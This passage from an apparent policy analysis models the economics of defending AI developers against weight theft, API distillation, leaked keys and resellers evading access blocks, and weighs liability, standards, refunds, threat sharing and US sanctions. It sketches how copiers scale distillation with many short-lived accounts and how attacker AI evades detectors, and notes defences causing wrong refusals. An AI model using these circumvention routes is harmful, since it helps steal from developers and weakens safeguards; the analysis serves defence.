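| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are cheapest, the defender can't afford to deter them and spends all its money on faster repair. When an attack costs 0.6, the defender buys enough defence and faster repair to make the attacker give up. When an attack costs 4 or more, the defences already in place are enough to deter it. This pattern depends on the chosen prices, and the paper describes its parameters as illustrative.

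It also depends on the loss growing with time. A stolen API key runs up a bill until someone cancels it, so fast cancellation is worth paying for. The loss from stolen weights doesn't grow this way. Once the thief has a complete copy, repairing the network doesn't get it back, so the defender has to spend its money on stopping the theft before the copy is complete.

The paper also shows that a defender needs far fewer tests when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. With 1,000 possible attacks in ten families of 100, and tests that each try one attack at random, the defender needs about 29 tests on average to block them all, compared with about 7,500 if each repair blocks only the attack that the test found. This supports Anderson's older advice to remove whole classes of flaws, and it suggests paying engineers to find the cause behind each reported attack before paying for more testing.

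Bono's model, from May 2026, is about AI on both sides. The attacker's AI makes its attacks stronger and also weakens the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade a detector. Bono calls this weakening the adversarial discount. The model comes to

*odds of a breach* = *usual odds* × *attacker's strength* / (1 + *effect of the defender's AI*)

In an invented example, the usual chance of a breach is 20 per cent, and the attacker can buy AI that multiplies its strength by 1.5 and halves the effect of the defender's AI.

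| Effect of the defender's AI | Chance of a breach, attacker without AI | Chance of a breach, attacker with AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 27.3% | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 8.9 points |
| 4 | 4.8% | 11.1% | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.1 points |

A little defensive AI raises the attacker's return on its own AI, because there is now a defence to weaken, but a lot of defensive AI lowers that return again. If a breach is worth $10 million to the attacker and the AI costs $800,000, the attacker buys it only when the defender has a little defensive AI. The defender has then paid for AI and still faces a 20 per cent chance of a breach, the same as before. If it had bought a lot of defensive AI from the start, the chance would have fallen to 4.8 per cent.

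Bono thinks this trap is mostly in the past, because AI is now so cheap that attackers use it whatever the defender does. In that case, more defensive AI always helps, but less than a test against old attack methods would suggest. A defence that held breaches to 4.8 per cent in such a test would allow 11.1 per cent in actual use. Both this model and the Stackelberg model are theoretical, and nobody has fitted either to data from real attacks.

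### Who bears the loss

| Event | Developer | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or insights | A shorter lead over rivals, and the cost of repairs | Little | Harm from a model without safeguards |
| Copying through the API | Future sales | Wrong refusals caused by the defences | Harm if the copy lacks safeguards, but also cheaper models |
| Leaked key | Computing costs, if it refunds the customer | The bill | Little, unless the thief attacks others |
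| Fraud or attacks using the model | Some damage to its reputation | Little | Nearly all of the loss |

A provider can profit when a thief uses a customer's leaked key. Suppose the thief uses $10,000 of tokens at list price, and the computing costs the provider $3,000. If the customer pays the bill, the provider is $7,000 better off. It may still lose the customer, but it has less reason to stop the theft than the customer does, even though it can see the sudden rise in use first. Anderson traced the carelessness of British banks to the same arrangement, in which customers bore the losses.

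**Liability** would make developers pay for harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay the public's $30 billion would choose to raise its security budget from $140 million to $240 million, without a regulator having to know which measures work best. But a company can't pay more than it has. If only $5 billion remained after its own losses, it would plan for damages of that amount and spend about $169 million on security. Victims would also struggle to prove that a particular theft caused their harm, which might occur years later and in another country. And since copying leaves the original in place, a theft can go unnoticed, so a company that feared lawsuits would have a reason not to look for one. Liability works better for failures that are easy to trace, such as ignoring a reported flaw.

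**Mandatory standards** avoid some of these problems, because an inspector can check a company before anything goes wrong, even if the company couldn't pay damages. They suit the most dangerous models, where most of the loss from an attack would fall on the public. But rules go out of date quickly and may impose the same costs on companies with very different things to protect. Companies may also do only what they need to pass the inspection.

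American proposals are still fairly mild. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which is hard because developers also distil models with permission. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell tools for this. A draft of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum for the safeguards on powerful models and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

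A badly designed rule can seriously harm honest users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic can't verify nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, as described in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

**Refunds for hijacked accounts** would reverse the provider's incentive in the leaked-key example. A provider that had to cancel the $10,000 bill would lose $3,000 from the theft instead of gaining $7,000, and would have a reason to switch on spending caps by default. But full refunds would leave customers with little reason to guard their keys, and would invite fraud, since a reseller could use $10,000 of tokens on its own account and then report a theft. A fair compromise is for the customer to pay the first $1,000 or so and the provider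 to cover the rest, unless the customer had turned off the cap.

**Shared threat intelligence** has the strongest theoretical support of the four. Bono considers a defender with many systems to protect and a fixed number of analysts. Suppose that on a single system, a unit of the attacker's AI changes the risk half as much as a unit of the defender's, a ratio of 0.5. With ten systems and no sharing between analysts, the ratio rises to 5. It falls to 0.9 if each system gets half the benefit of the warnings from the other nine, and to 0.5 with full sharing.

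That calculation applies within one organisation. Bono argues, without deriving it formally, that the same holds between organisations, and that companies will share too little information. If a warning costs one provider $100,000 to prepare and saves each of ten providers, including that one, $50,000, the ten together gain $400,000 after the cost of preparing it, but the provider that prepared it loses $50,000. Companies may also overspend on private defences that only divert attackers to other companies. A government could pay for the warnings or require them. However, shared warnings can spread wrongful bans, expose customers' data and show rivals where a company is weak. Sharing also does little to prevent the initial break-in when an attacker comes through a compromised supplier, though it may help afterwards. Sharing still seems the cheapest of the four to start, provided that companies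 don't pass on what customers wrote.

### Penalties as a cost to attackers

A hypothetical reseller supplies $100,000 of use a month from shared subscriptions at a 60 per cent discount and makes a monthly profit of $28,000. If it faced a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing $200,000 in seized money and legal costs, its expected profit would fall to $18,000. It would close only if the chance rose above 14 per cent. For an operator in a country that doesn't pursue resellers, the chance may be near zero, in which case a heavier penalty would barely reduce its expected profit.

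The Justice Department's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* describes two cases from April 2024 that show the difference. Shakeeb Ahmed, a former security engineer who stole over $12 million from two cryptocurrency exchanges, was sentenced to three years in prison. Prosecutors also charged four Iranians with a hacking campaign on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Unless those four enter a country that will hand them over, the charges mostly limit where they can travel.

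Authorities can often reach middlemen more easily than the people they work for. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a man named Hsu and his company received over $50 million from China. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some AI resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. These resellers are similarly exposed when the shell company is American, because a court can freeze its bank account.

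Feldman and his co-authors argued in Lawfare in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to act against these resellers. According to Just Security, the main tools against distillation are the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and financial sanctions under emergency powers. Just Security recommends applying them in stages. This makes economic sense because a company already under the full penalty has nothing more to lose by continuing.

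There is some evidence that a listing alone doesn't stop copying. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, on the grounds that it was aiding China's military modernisation, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu was distilling Claude in mid-2026. For a company not yet listed, the expected loss from a listing has to exceed the gain from copying. If distillation saved a firm $30 million in pay and cost $5.3 million, as in the earlier low estimate, and a listing would cost it $200 million, the firm would stop only if it put the chance of being listed above 12 per cent.

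### US measures by late 2026

By mid-October 2026 the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The main proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026) by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The bill does not seem to have become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging its passage (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

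Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of people and companies that had carried out or directed extraction attacks in the past year. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to add them, and any affiliates they own at least half of, to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property, according to PolicyRisk. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models.

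A public list would need better evidence than the agencies' September advisory, which named several models that were released too late to have been used as it alleged. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, also objects that Washington is inconsistent in defending American developers' training on the world's writing as fair use while calling Chinese training on American models' outputs an attack. The comparison is weaker when the copier used stolen keys or false identities, so penalties for those acts are easier to defend than penalties for distillation itself.

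The strongest measure in force restricts the supply of chips. From 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

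As described, the rule controls computing power and does not cover someone who uses Claude or GPT through a reseller. It would also do little to stop a firm from training on replies it had already collected. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips could train a student model on all of Alibaba's alleged exchanges in about a month, even if every exchange was long.

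### Why states are harder to deter

A state can pay and promote its hackers for acts that an American court would punish, and it can refuse to hand them over, so charging them hardly changes the state's expected return. Governments can also tolerate or reward private firms. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that Beijing isn't especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using American models, and that each new control by the providers has created a market for ways around it. An essay in Lawfare points out that sanctions don't affect the rewards that Chinese cities offer AI developers, such as vouchers for computing power.

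Companies named on a list can also change their names easily. The Atlantic Council, drawing on its research into the spyware industry, argues that controls on named companies lag behind a market in which firms keep changing their corporate structure. It recommends rules that also cover subsidiaries and resellers.

The law can still raise a state's costs by punishing the people it needs abroad. American courts imprisoned Abouammo, though not the Saudi official who paid him. Insiders will also want larger bribes if they are more likely to be caught. The law can partly reach a large developer that wants American chips, customers or investors. It can't reach a state intelligence service that works from its own country and keeps what it steals, so money is better spent on protecting the weights against that attacker.

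### Comparing two defences

A developer can compare two defences by how much cost each adds for the attacker per dollar spent:

1. Choose one attacker and one route, and estimate what the attack costs now.
2. Estimate what it would cost with each defence. If a defence lowers the chance of success instead, use the fall in the attacker's expected return.
3. Find the price of the attacker's next best option, and ignore any added cost beyond it.
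4. Add up what the defence costs everyone, including honest users.
5. Divide the added cost by that total, then repeat with less favourable assumptions.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a copier wants 16 million long exchanges at 20 cents each, or $3.2 million. Each account costs $20 and lasts 667 exchanges, so the copier needs about 24,000 accounts, which add $480,000 and bring the total to $3.68 million. Equally useful training data would cost it $6 million elsewhere. The provider is choosing between banning accounts faster and checking the identity of every new customer. It expects 2 million new customers a year, and each check would cost the provider $1 and take the customer five minutes, worth $5. Faster bans would cost the provider $1 million a year and wrongly cut off 5,000 customers, who would lose $50 each.

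| | Faster bans | Identity checks for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Accounts last 100 exchanges | Accounts cost $50 |
| Accounts the copier needs | 160,000 | 24,000 |
| Copier's total cost | $6.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Added cost, up to the $6 million limit | $2.32 million | $0.72 million |
| Cost to the provider | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost to honest customers | $0.25 million | $10 million |
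| Attacker cost added per dollar spent | $1.86 | $0.06 |

For each dollar the provider spends, faster bans add about 30 times as much to the copier's costs as identity checks do. They also push those costs past $6 million, so the copier goes elsewhere, while identity checks leave the campaign running. Before spending the $1.25 million, the provider should still check that the copying would cost it, or the public, more than that.

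The result depends heavily on the price of an account. If the copier can buy accounts in bulk for $5, faster bans add only $0.68 million to the cost of the campaign, or 54 cents per dollar spent. They are still the better purchase, but the campaign costs $4 million and continues. To raise that cost above $6 million, the provider would have to ban each account within about 28 exchanges.
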